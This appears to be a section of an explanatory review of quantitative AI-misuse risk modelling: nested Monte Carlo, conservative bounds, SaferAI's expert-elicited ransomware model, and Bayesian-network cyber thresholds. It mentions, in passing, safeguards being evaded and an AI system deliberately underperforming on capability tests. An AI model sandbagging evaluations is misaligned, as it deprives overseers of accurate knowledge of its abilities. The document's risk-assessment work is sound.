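The Monte Carlo simulation draws only the starting dates at random. In the published outline of the program, every run uses the same number of attempts, the same damage and the same success curves. The program also adds up probabilities of success instead of drawing at random whether each attempt succeeds. So the simulation covers part of the aleatory uncertainty and none of the epistemic uncertainty about the parameters. More runs would smooth the curve but wouldn't show whether novices make 10 attempts a year or 20.

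That difference reverses the conclusion. With 20 attempts a year, the uplift in the worked example is $3 million before the failure, still well below the limit. After the failure, it crosses the limit in about 25 days, so a developer that takes a month to respond is too late.

Nested Monte Carlo simulation, also called two-dimensional Monte Carlo, deals with this by putting one loop inside another. *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (2024) describes how nuclear engineers use it. Applied to the uplift model, it would work like this:

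1. In the outer loop, draw one value for each parameter that nobody knows exactly, such as the number of attempts per year.
2. In the inner loop, keep those values fixed and simulate the deployment many times, varying only chance events. Record a summary, such as the average yearly harm or the delay before the risk crosses the limit.
3. Return to the outer loop, draw new parameters and repeat.

Each pass through the outer loop produces one summary, and the spread of the summaries shows the epistemic uncertainty. The exceedance probability is the share of summaries above the limit.

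A simplified version can be worked out by hand. Suppose specialists give a probability of one half to 10 attempts a year, and one quarter each to 5 and 20. They are similarly unsure whether the safeguards multiply the time needed by 1.5, 2 or 3, with 2 the most likely. The table shows, for each of the nine combinations, how many months after a complete failure the uplift would pass $5 million a year.

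| Attempts per year | Time multiplied by 1.5 | Time multiplied by 2 | Time multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Never | Never | Never |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 20 | Already over | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The most likely combination gives a delay of 3.2 months. But if the two uncertainties are independent, there is a 19 per cent chance that the delay is less than a month or that the uplift is already over the limit before anything fails. Running the paper's simulation once with the best estimates would not show this. The outer loop also affects the safety case's main claim, which is about *expected* harm. Averaged over the nine combinations, the uplift before any failure is $1.8 million a year, compared with $1.5 million using the best estimates.

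The outer loop is enough for some questions, because the equations already give the average harm for any set of parameters. The inner loop matters when someone needs to know how much harm varies from year to year. In the worked example, the expected harm is $2.7 million a year, but about 97 years out of 100 have no damage and the others have $100 million or more.

Drawing the parameters and the chance events together in a single loop would be simpler, but it would not distinguish uncertainty about the parameters from chance, as Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) warn in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). A 3 per cent chance of a successful attack this year could mean that attacks are known to succeed about once in 33 years, or that they will almost certainly not succeed unless specialists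 have badly misjudged the threat. More research could change the estimate substantially only in the second case.

Nested simulation has drawbacks too. According to Benford and colleagues, it needs a professional statistician, and non-specialists can understand its results but not the process that produces them. It also doesn't guarantee that different analyses will agree. *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond* (Simon, 1999) applied four probabilistic methods, two of them nested simulations, to one polluted US lake. The estimates of high-end risk ranged from 2 in 10,000 to 33 in 10,000.

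### Conservative bounds instead of distributions

Clymer and colleagues instead give each uncertain input a conservative bound and argue that the true risk must be lower than the resulting estimate. For example, the developer in their example hires testers who are more competent than the average novice and have at least as many resources, so novices should need more time than the testers did. Specialists are also supposed to estimate the model's other parameters conservatively.

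Such bounds are easier to defend than distributions because a developer who claims "at most 20 attempts a year" has to justify only one number, rather than a probability for every possible number. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a formal version of this idea for software, in which an assessor accepts a program only if the worst possible value of a probability would still be acceptable.

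Bounds can also save work. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Case Studies* (2014), if conservative assumptions produce a very low risk estimate, no further analysis is needed, provided that the scenario and the model are correct. If the estimate is high, the true risk may still be low, so the agency considers whether a more refined analysis is worth the extra work. A developer could likewise build a nested simulation only for an assistant that fails under conservative bounds.

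But the conservative direction for an estimate isn't always obvious. Uplift is a difference, so a high estimate of what people can do *without* the assistant makes the assistant look safer. If novices without the assistant were twice as likely to succeed as the worked example assumes, and nothing else changed, the uplift would fall from $1.5 million to $0.3 million.

*Q* has a similar problem. Clymer and colleagues recommend an upper bound on the number of requests to keep the case conservative, which is cautious in some of the safeguard tests. In the equation for *p*₂, however, a lower bound is the cautious choice, because more requests in the same period mean more time lost to safeguards. Doubling *Q* in the worked example, with *p*₁ unchanged, would reduce the uplift to zero.

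Even when every bound is conservative, multiplying them gives a result more conservative than the individual bounds, as happened with the four 95th percentiles in the earlier calculation of yearly risk. Bogen (1994) calls this "creeping safety" in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*. If *n* independent lognormal inputs are equally uncertain and the analyst sets each to its 95th percentile, the logarithm of their product is 1.645 × √*n* standard deviations above its median. Two inputs give the 99th percentile and four give the 99.95th. With four inputs, a developer that meant to accept a 1 in 20 chance of underestimating the risk has accepted a 1 in 2,000 chance instead.

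Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, examined five published simulations as well as simple products, and found that this effect was dramatic in some cases and less notable in others. Correlation between the inputs reduces the effect. If the inputs always rose and fell together, setting each to its 95th percentile would give exactly the 95th percentile of the risk. For AI misuse, where some of the inputs are probably correlated, the result is likely to fall between that case and the case of independent inputs.

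In the small nested example, the pessimistic values are 20 attempts a year and safeguards that multiply the time by only 1.5. Together they give an uplift of $7.1 million, so a developer relying on bounds would not release the assistant. The specialists thought there was only a 1 in 16 chance that both values were that bad, and every other combination starts below the limit. People can reasonably disagree about whether a 1 in 16 chance is too high, but someone who saw only the $7.1 million figure would not know that the decision depended on this.

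American environmental regulators have faced this criticism for decades. *Perils of Prudence* says most agencies would choose the more alarming of two sets of assumptions "even if it were much less likely to be accurate". The EPA paper acknowledges that such estimates are conservative to an unknown degree, which makes it harder to compare risks or ways of managing them. Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily, and they call for reliable evaluations that avoid this.

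Food-safety assessors partly remedy this by attaching a probability to each bound. In an example from EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the concentration of a substance in food exceeds 10 milligrams per kilogram, and less than a 5 per cent chance that someone eats more than 0.2 kilograms of the food a day. The chance that their daily intake exceeds 10 × 0.2 = 2 milligrams is then less than 10 + 5 = 15 per cent. This method, called probability bounds analysis, does not require complete distributions, and the result holds however the two uncertainties are correlated.

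With this method, a developer could set a bound for each of the uplift model's seven inputs that has at most a 1 per cent chance of being too optimistic. The chance that the calculated uplift was too low would then be at most 7 per cent. The true chance might be far smaller, so the bounds still compound, but the method replaces the word "conservative" with a number that a regulator can compare with a rule. EFSA used the method for *Risks for animal and human health*, an assessment of a group of industrial pollutants in food. Assessors repeated the calculation for every pairing of three exposure experts with three toxicology experts, so that the results reflected the experts' disagreements.

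Neither bounds nor distributions can make up for missing evidence, and the only evidence the example safety case lists for its parameter estimates is "expert assessment". The same specialists would provide either a full distribution or a 1 per cent bound on the number of attempts, and for the bound they would have to estimate the extreme values they know least about. The 7 per cent also covers only the inputs, and would not include an error in the model's structure, such as not accounting for people who make attempts because the assistant exists.

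Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but advise caution when a safety case is highly sensitive to the model's details. A developer can test its own case's sensitivity in minutes by changing one parameter at a time.

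## Risk models that turn benchmark scores into distributions of damage

The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues relies on expert estimates, but the developer in their example is imaginary and did not have to collect any. The research organisation SaferAI has collected estimates from specialists and uses them to convert a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark into a distribution of damage per year.

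Murray and colleagues set out SaferAI's method in December 2025. It has six steps:

1. Choose a few scenarios to represent a much larger field of risk.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI.
4. Choose a benchmark for each factor.
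5. Ask experts what the factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Fit a distribution to each answer and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its models cover whole attacks, whereas the group's earlier pilot linked one benchmark to one factor.

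### A ransomware attack without AI

The possible attackers, targets and types of attack gave 560 combinations. The team, advised by four cybersecurity experts, removed unrealistic and near-duplicate combinations and favoured common attacks that AI seemed likely to help. The nine that remained range from amateurs who redirect a company's invoices by phishing to a state that steals missile designs. The team measured all harm in dollars.

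In the paper's most fully documented scenario, criminals use a flaw in web software to break into a company with $10 million to $50 million in revenue. They copy its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. Each criminal group has about ten people and $1 million.

No register of such groups exists, so the team estimated their number. It started with an assumed 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by its developers, and took about 200 of them to be groups of the right size. It then multiplied by the share that attack companies of this size (40 per cent), the share that both steal and encrypt data (40 per cent), and the share that get in through a software flaw (29 per cent). That leaves about ten groups, each making about 200 attempts a year.

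An attempt succeeds only if the criminals complete nine uncertain steps. Multiplying the most likely probability for each step gives 6.4 per cent. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, because about 30 per cent of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The yearly damage is then:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

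The figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between three estimates: 150 from the work an attack takes, 350 from the number of successes that gangs report, and 400 from the income a group would need. But the last two assume that 10 per cent of attempts succeed, while the model uses 6.4 per cent. At 6.4 per cent, they rise to about 550 and 625, both above the 500 that the team uses as its 95th percentile. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, and this inconsistency is a good example. Using 400 attempts instead of 200 would double the estimated damage.

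The ranges also involve judgement. The number of groups has a 5th percentile of 1 and a 95th percentile of 40. The team calculated the lower figure by setting three of the shares to low values together, and the upper figure by setting all three to high values. If the shares are independent, these choices compound in the same way as conservative bounds, and the range probably covers more than 90 per cent of the distribution.

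A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test one reviewer, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This suggests that he would catch large errors, but a reviewer who starts from a finished estimate may still stay too close to it.

### Linking a score to the steps of an attack

The team examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and used two. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team linked each factor to whichever benchmark seemed more relevant.

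For each factor, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagined an AI system that could solve it and every easier one more than nine times in ten. They then estimated what the factor would be if criminals had full access to that system. Each answer consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them.

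Real models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the team needed a rule for placing them on the scale. On BountyBench, the best AI agent with published results had found five flaws, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team credited the agent with the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, but also three much harder ones. Having three tries at each task inflated the agent's score, but the lack of published results for newer models makes the estimate of AI's abilities too low.

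The human experts had considered fewer tasks, so the team used a different task for their estimates. The paper's text ranks this task 13th, but its table ranks it 16th. If the table is right, the rule should have selected the third-easiest task, and the human estimates for late-2025 AI are too high.

The benchmarks also fit some factors badly. Neither tests phishing, yet amateur phishing is the scenario in which late-2025 AI raised the estimated damage most. The team linked ransom negotiation to Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well criminals could encrypt a victim's files. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

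Saturation is a more general problem, because once a model can solve every task, the risk model estimates the same damage for it and every stronger model. GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of Cybench in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half of the tasks it attempted in 2025, so the benchmark was approaching saturation when SaferAI published its risk model. SaferAI's answer is to choose only unsaturated benchmarks and to add evidence from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour), uplift trials and incident reports as it becomes available. The method can accept such evidence, but the experts would have to re-estimate every factor for each new indicator. Uplift trials are also expensive and apply only to the model tested, which is why the team began with benchmarks.

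### From best guesses to a distribution

The team fitted a Beta distribution to each probability. For quantities such as the number of groups, it used a PERT distribution, a Beta curve stretched between a lowest value *a* and a highest value *b*. If the most likely value is *m*, the mean is:

μ = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

For the number of groups, a curve from 0 to about 70 that peaks at 10 roughly fits the baseline range. Its mean is (0 + 4 × 10 + 70) / 6, or about 18. A developer who used only the most likely value, 10, would underestimate the average number of groups, and the average damage, by almost half.

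The table shows the main factors at three levels of AI ability, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The figures with AI come from language models simulating experts, because the paper gives this breakdown only for the simulated experts.

| Factor | Without AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
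| Success in entering the network | 60% (25–90) | 66% (18–93) | 77% (25–92) |
| Success in running their own code | 50% (20–90) | 61% (10–92) | 60% (23–90) |
| Success in gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90) | 76% (18–95) | 82% (26–95) |
| Success in spreading to other machines | 65% (50–80) | 70% (45–86) | 71% (46–89) |
| Success in encrypting files | 80% (60–90) | 82% (69–93) | 84% (69–95) |
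| Victims who pay | 30% (15–50) | 34% (12–63) | 30% (12–62) |
| Recovery cost ($ thousand) | 650 (300–1,500) | 703 (279–1,839) | 761 (381–1,533) |

No single factor changes dramatically, but the changes multiply. Multiplying the most likely values in each column gives roughly $100 million without AI, $245 million with late-2025 AI and $555 million with AI that solves both benchmarks. On a log scale, higher success rates account for about 57 per cent of the first increase and extra groups for about 21 per cent. At the highest level of AI ability, the shares are 44 and 34 per cent. The team did not ask how AI would change the remaining four steps because they were already at least 85 per cent likely to succeed.

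However, Murray and colleagues warn that multiplying most likely values is statistically unsound, because the product is not the mean, median or most likely value of the total. They instead ran 100,000 Monte Carlo samples, with these results for yearly damage:

| AI ability | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-2025 AI | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
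| AI that solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million here is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the $102 million for a world without AI is a product of most likely values. The two are not comparable, so their similarity does not mean that late-2025 AI made no difference.

The 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th with late-2025 AI, and 96 times the 5th with AI that solves both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues found that the distributions for almost all the scenarios spread out as AI improves. In this scenario, the range widens in dollars but narrows as a ratio.

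Even such a wide distribution can inform a decision. Suppose a government wanted this kind of attack to cause less than $1 billion of damage a year. If the distributions are roughly lognormal, the chance of exceeding that limit is about 10 per cent with late-2025 AI and 19 per cent with AI that solves both benchmarks, though the most likely damage in each case is far below the limit.

### Chance, extreme losses and independence

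The simulation by Clymer and colleagues varied only the timing of attacks and kept the parameters fixed. Each run of SaferAI's simulation instead draws one value for every parameter and calculates the average damage from them, so the results show epistemic uncertainty but leave out chance. Leaving out chance matters little for ransomware. The baseline implies about 128 successful attacks a year, and chance would typically change that number by only about 9 per cent, compared with a 200-fold range from uncertainty about the parameters. But an attack on a power grid might succeed only once in many years, so a single year's damage could be very far from the average.

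Extreme losses are a bigger omission. The experts gave ranges for the average damage per attack, and an average is hard to estimate when a few very expensive attacks make up much of the total. Murray and colleagues think this probably makes their totals too low and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

Assuming independence probably also understates the damage. In the model, the number of groups does not rise with the probability of success, although more reliable attacks would presumably attract more criminals. As in the constructed example, a positive correlation would raise the mean and lengthen the tail. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a shared cause, such as the attackers' skill, or using copulas, which are functions that link separate distributions. They kept the cyber models simpler, and each extra link would require more estimates from experts who already had dozens to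 make.

The estimates allow for some dependence between steps, because the experts assumed at each step that the previous one had succeeded, and all the estimates depend on the same AI system's ability. The model holds defences constant because the team thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. This could make the estimate too high, since a company that has just lost $650,000 has a strong incentive to improve its security.

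### The human panel

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part, working only on the ransomware scenario. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty, then revise them after an online discussion led by superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The procedure resembles the one American nuclear regulators used for NUREG-1150.

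The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

Their reasons also differed. Some expected AI to bring in new groups that had lacked technical skill. Others thought joining a ransomware operation was the harder barrier, since one such operation, LockBit, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. They also disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom, and a better benchmark score would not settle either question.

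If everyone has the same evidence, an expert who is far from the group's average has a reason to give a wider range. The team measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, using a correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were probably overconfident or underconfident. Some answers also looked like lapses, since one expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline and another gave the same answer for every task linked to a factor. These results don't show who was right, because all nine experts could be wrong.

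To pool the answers, the simulation picks one expert at random for each run and uses that person's distributions for every factor. This gives all nine experts equal weight and keeps each person's answers together. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups and a 5 per cent success rate, and another expects 40 groups and 20 per cent. Keeping their answers together gives an average of (10 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.2) / 2 = 4.25 successes per round of attempts. Averaging each factor across the experts first would give only 25 × 0.125 ≈ 3.1, because it ignores that the same person is more pessimistic about both.

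The pooled distribution has such a long upper tail that its mean is above its 75th percentile.

### Language models posing as experts

The human panel was slow and expensive, and the nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, so SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight scenarios. It instructed the model to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware engineer or an intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

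The team also ran this procedure on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the human panel. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. These quantities are multiplied together, so errors in the same direction compound. If the number of groups, the attempts and the damage were all 70 per cent too low, the total would be 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, of the human figure. The actual estimates of the increase in damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. If the humans were right, the dollar figures in the two tables above are much too low.

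The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Five personas from one language model share the same training, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The personas sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a harder task than for an easier one, even though an AI system that can solve the harder task can, by definition, solve the easier one. Unlike the human experts' uncertainty, theirs did not grow steadily as AI improved.

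Murray and colleagues report more encouraging results. The simulated experts could tell from descriptions which Cybench tasks were harder, and they changed their estimates sensibly when the attacker became more skilled or the target better defended. For AI systems with known scores on both benchmarks, the estimates based on each differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These tests show that the estimates are fairly consistent, which is easier to establish than their accuracy.

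### What drove the increase in nine scenarios

Late-2025 AI increased the estimated mean damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, large-company ransomware and state espionage. The simulated experts explained the reductions by saying that AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers.

But part of the decrease comes from the method. The baselines often had long upper tails, and the simulated experts tended to replace these baselines with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. In the ransomware example, the baseline has a most likely value of 10 groups and a mean of about 18. If an estimator kept the same most likely value but gave a range of 5 to 15, the mean would fall to about 10, and the estimated damage would drop by more than 40 per cent. This effect could also be making the increase look smaller in the seven scenarios where damage rose.

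In some scenarios AI increased risk mostly by bringing in more attackers, and in others mostly by raising success rates or the damage per attack. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, either with late-2025 AI or with AI that solves both benchmarks. Among the steps of an attack, AI generally helped most with getting into the network, running code there and doing the final damage, but the pattern varied a lot.

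One input dominated the uncertainty in the constructed example, but Murray and colleagues found that all four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total. One good uplift trial would therefore narrow these distributions only modestly.

### Asking for the total directly

Experts might do just as well without the detailed model if someone described the AI system and asked them to estimate the yearly damage. They could then consider anything they thought important, including better defences, police action and new kinds of attack, even if the formula left it out. A detailed model may also hide disagreement. If specialists agree about each step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and SaferAI chose how to combine them without asking the specialists.

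Murray and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that dividing a question too finely forces the modeller to specify particular routes and "will inevitably miss some real-world possibilities". Experts may also imagine different routes for different steps, so their combined answers don't describe a coherent attack. They therefore stopped dividing a step when further detail seemed likely to add more error than it removed.

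SaferAI argues for breaking the estimate into narrow questions because each one requires an expert to keep fewer things in mind, and because the answers show where the risk comes from. A defender can use the finding that AI mainly helps criminals get into a network, but can do little with a total of $500 million. This is a good reason to build the model, but it does not show that the model's total is more accurate than a direct estimate. Neither SaferAI paper compares the two. The next panel could do so with little extra work by estimating the total before it starts on the 50 narrower questions.

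### What a developer would have to add

The cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, so they don't account for how well safeguards work. Murray and colleagues left this out because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards on the best AI models. They suggest multiplying the result by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. A developer would need to include that probability, or something like the time delay in Clymer and colleagues' model, to use the damage estimate to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient.

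The models also treat the benchmark score as accurate. If testers failed to draw out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperformed, every factor in all nine scenarios would be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such an error, once included, to matter more than any other parameter. So the elicitation gap, a minor source of variance in the constructed example, could be the largest one here.

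For now, SaferAI advises against using its exact figures to make decisions, though it thinks they can help people compare risks. It hopes to check its predictions against uplift trials and data on real attacks.

Monte Carlo Expected Threat scoring (MOCET), a biological counterpart published in 2025, aims to turn the help a language model gives a novice into an estimate of real-world risk. SaferAI also intends to use its own method for biological weapons, but the inputs will be harder to find. Ransomware gangs attack thousands of companies a year and leave records of payments and victims. Biological attacks are so rare that past cases mainly give an upper limit on their frequency, and Murray and colleagues expect to find fewer specialists who understand both biology and AI.

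## A cyber risk threshold stated as a probability

A developer can't use a distribution of damage like SaferAI's to decide whether to release a model unless someone has also set a limit. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose that limits for cyberattacks should be stated as probabilities instead of levels of model capability, and that developers should calculate the probabilities with a Bayesian network. They do not say what the limit should be.

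Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of the main AI companies and found that most are yes-or-no cut-offs that rely on words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A few contain numbers. Magic, which builds coding models, sets its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled productivity on key cyber operations, but it later dropped that figure. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one that causes over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These numbers measure a model's ability or the size of a harm, and none is a probability.

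### How a Bayesian network works

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities and the influences between them. Each quantity is a node that can be in one of several states. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second, and the first is called a parent of the second. Each node has a table that lists the probabilities of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has a single starting probability for each state.

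The following network has three nodes, and all its numbers are invented. The model's capability is high (20 per cent) or low (80 per cent). Companies' defences are weak (40 per cent) or strong (60 per cent). Arrows run from both nodes to a third, which is whether a serious attack succeeds within a year. To find the probability of any complete set of states, the analyst multiplies one entry from each table:

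P(capability, defences, attack) = P(capability) × P(defences) × P(attack | capability, defences)

The vertical bar means "given".

| Capability | Defences | Probability of this combination | Chance of a serious attack | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Weak | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| High | Strong | 12% | 2% | 0.24% |
| Low | Weak | 32% | 2% | 0.64% |
| Low | Strong | 48% | 0.5% | 0.24% |
| Total | | 100% | | 1.92% |

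Suppose the limit is 3 per cent a year, so the model is below it. Testers then give the model a difficult hacking exercise, and it succeeds. The analyst thinks that a highly capable model would succeed 80 per cent of the time and a less capable one 10 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the model is highly capable:

P(high | success) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67 per cent

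With that figure in place of 20 per cent, the chance of a serious attack doubles to 3.8 per cent, which is over the limit. If the model had failed the exercise, the chance would have fallen to 1.3 per cent.

The same test could have triggered a capability threshold, but the network also helps the developer decide what to do next. If the developer could ensure strong defences, perhaps by giving defenders early access to the model, the chance of an attack would fall to 1.5 per cent, even though the model would be just as capable. The network can also be used to reason from an outcome back to its causes. If a serious attack happened before anyone ran the test, the probability that defences were weak would rise from 40 to 75 per cent.

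The answer depends heavily on the tables. If weaker models would succeed at the exercise 30 per cent of the time instead of 10, the same success would raise the chance of an attack only to 2.7 per cent, still below the limit. The release decision would then depend on a guess about how often weaker models succeed at the exercise.

### The phishing network

Jackson and colleagues start from a threshold stated in words, which they adapted from *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper by some of the same researchers. A model crosses the threshold if its knowledge, use of tools and ease of access change attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or if the threat changes rapidly or dramatically. They then work through one part of this threat, phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal information or get into a network.

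One node in Jackson and colleagues' network is the increase in phishing due to AI, which has four possible states. Its probabilities might depend on how easily attackers can get offensive AI tools and how well current filters detect phishing. Another diagram includes nodes for the AI's command of language and for email filtering, and ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. Jackson and colleagues present these diagrams as illustrations and call the small networks they built "toy" models. Serious harm would require further steps after the email is opened, so a limit on harm would need nodes for what the attacker does next, much like the later steps in SaferAI's ransomware scenario.

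The evidence for the tables would come from capability tests, red-teaming, threat intelligence, incident records, studies of how employees behave, and experts. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, an automated system researched its targets and wrote them phishing messages, and 54 per cent clicked. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages had a click rate of 12 per cent. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97 per cent of phishing messages with no false alarms. An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020.

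It is hard to say which probabilities these figures imply. More than two of those five years came before ChatGPT's release, so we can't tell from the count how much of the increase was due to AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports may overstate threats such as phishing to increase demand for security products. They also acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities.

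They do suggest a way to combine experts' judgement with data, which is to treat an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary observations, with more observations the more confident the expert is. Suppose an expert thinks that 20 per cent of employees would open a certain message, and is as confident as if they had observed 50 employees. The estimate then counts as 10 out of 50 employees opening it. If 40 out of 100 employees open it in a trial, the combined estimate is (10 + 40) / (50 + 100), or 33 per cent.

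The finished network would give a probability for each level of risk, such as low, medium, high or intolerable. Jackson and colleagues want developers, independent evaluators and oversight bodies to agree when such results should halt development, restrict a model's release or speed up investment in safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues also mention deployment pauses and mandatory audits in their workshop paper on open problems in risk modelling. These responses are only examples, and nobody has yet specified how probable "intolerable" would have to be to trigger any of them.

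### Networks and simulations

The workshop paper compares the network with SaferAI's approach, which follows particular attacks step by step and so helps to identify the steps where AI makes the most difference. The network includes less operational detail and concentrates on how capabilities, attackers and defences together determine whether the risk crosses a threshold. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models, because a model that shows well whether risk is over a limit may be poor at showing which safeguard would reduce it most. Two models might disagree about the yearly damage but rank the safeguards in the same order, which would be enough to choose a safeguard but not to enforce a limit.

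In the January paper, Jackson and colleagues list Monte Carlo simulation as an alternative to Bayesian networks, but object that it typically needs historical data to define its distributions. The objection is weak, because SaferAI built its distributions largely from expert estimates, and the probability tables in a Bayesian network also have to come from data or experts.

Monte Carlo sampling is one way to compute a Bayesian network, and analysts often use it when a network is too large for an exact calculation. In the three-node example, a program would draw the capability and the defences at random, then use the tables to draw the test result and whether an attack succeeds. In 10,000 draws, the model would succeed at the exercise about 2,400 times, and about 92 of those draws would include a serious attack, which is again 3.8 per cent. The January paper cites SaferAI's cyber models as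 an example of Bayesian networks, while the workshop paper describes the same models as Monte Carlo simulations.

Sampling can also handle uncertainty about the tables themselves. Suppose the chance of an attack when capability is high and defences are weak could be anywhere from 3 to 30 per cent, rather than exactly 10. The overall chance could then be anywhere from 2.0 to 9.2 per cent. If the analyst drew that entry in the outer loop of a nested simulation, the results would show how likely the overall chance was to exceed the limit.

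### Loops, tables and data

The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, but cybersecurity has many feedback loops. Attacks lead companies to improve their defences, which leads attackers to change their methods. An analyst can work around this by giving each node a separate copy for every month, so that January's attacks affect February's defences, but this adds many more probabilities to estimate.

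The tables also grow quickly. In the example, the attack node has two parents with two states each, so its table needs four probabilities. With ten two-state parents, it would need 1,024. If a node and its five parents had four states each, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of parent states, with three probabilities to estimate for each (the fourth follows because they add up to 100 per cent). That makes 3,072 estimates for one node, whereas SaferAI asked each of its experts for 50 in total. Analysts can keep tables small by allowing only success and failure as states, but this leaves out partial successes.

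The shortage of data is the most serious problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that Bayesian networks have been useful for other rare events, such as ship collisions and accidents that spread through chemical plants. Analysts can use a network to calculate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, but they have no direct way to check the answer. They could partly check the network by giving it only the evidence available before a known attack and seeing whether it predicts the attack. One possible test case is from 2025, when a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. Success on cases like this would still be weak evidence of how well the network predicts much larger attacks.

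### The form of the limit

Even if everyone agreed on 3 per cent, the rule would have to specify what must stay below it. After the successful test in the example, the analyst does not know the model's capability or the state of defences, and so has three possible values for the yearly chance of a serious attack:

- 0.5 per cent, with a probability of 20 per cent
- 2 per cent, with a probability of 53 per cent
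- 10 per cent, with a probability of 27 per cent

The model fails if the limit applies to the mean, which is 3.8 per cent, but passes if it applies to the median, which is 2 per cent. The 95th percentile is 10 per cent, and the probability of exceeding the limit is 27 per cent.

The probability of an attack that a network gives is the mean. If the network instead gives the probability that the risk is "intolerable", as Jackson and colleagues propose, that figure is an exceedance probability, and someone has to choose where intolerable risk begins and how large a chance of it to accept. An exceedance probability also does not show how far over the limit the risk might be. If the worst value in the example were 50 per cent instead of 10, the mean would rise to 14.5 per cent, but the exceedance probability would stay at 27 per cent. This is a good reason to put the main limit on the mean, as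 the American nuclear regulator does, and to publish the exceedance probability beside it.

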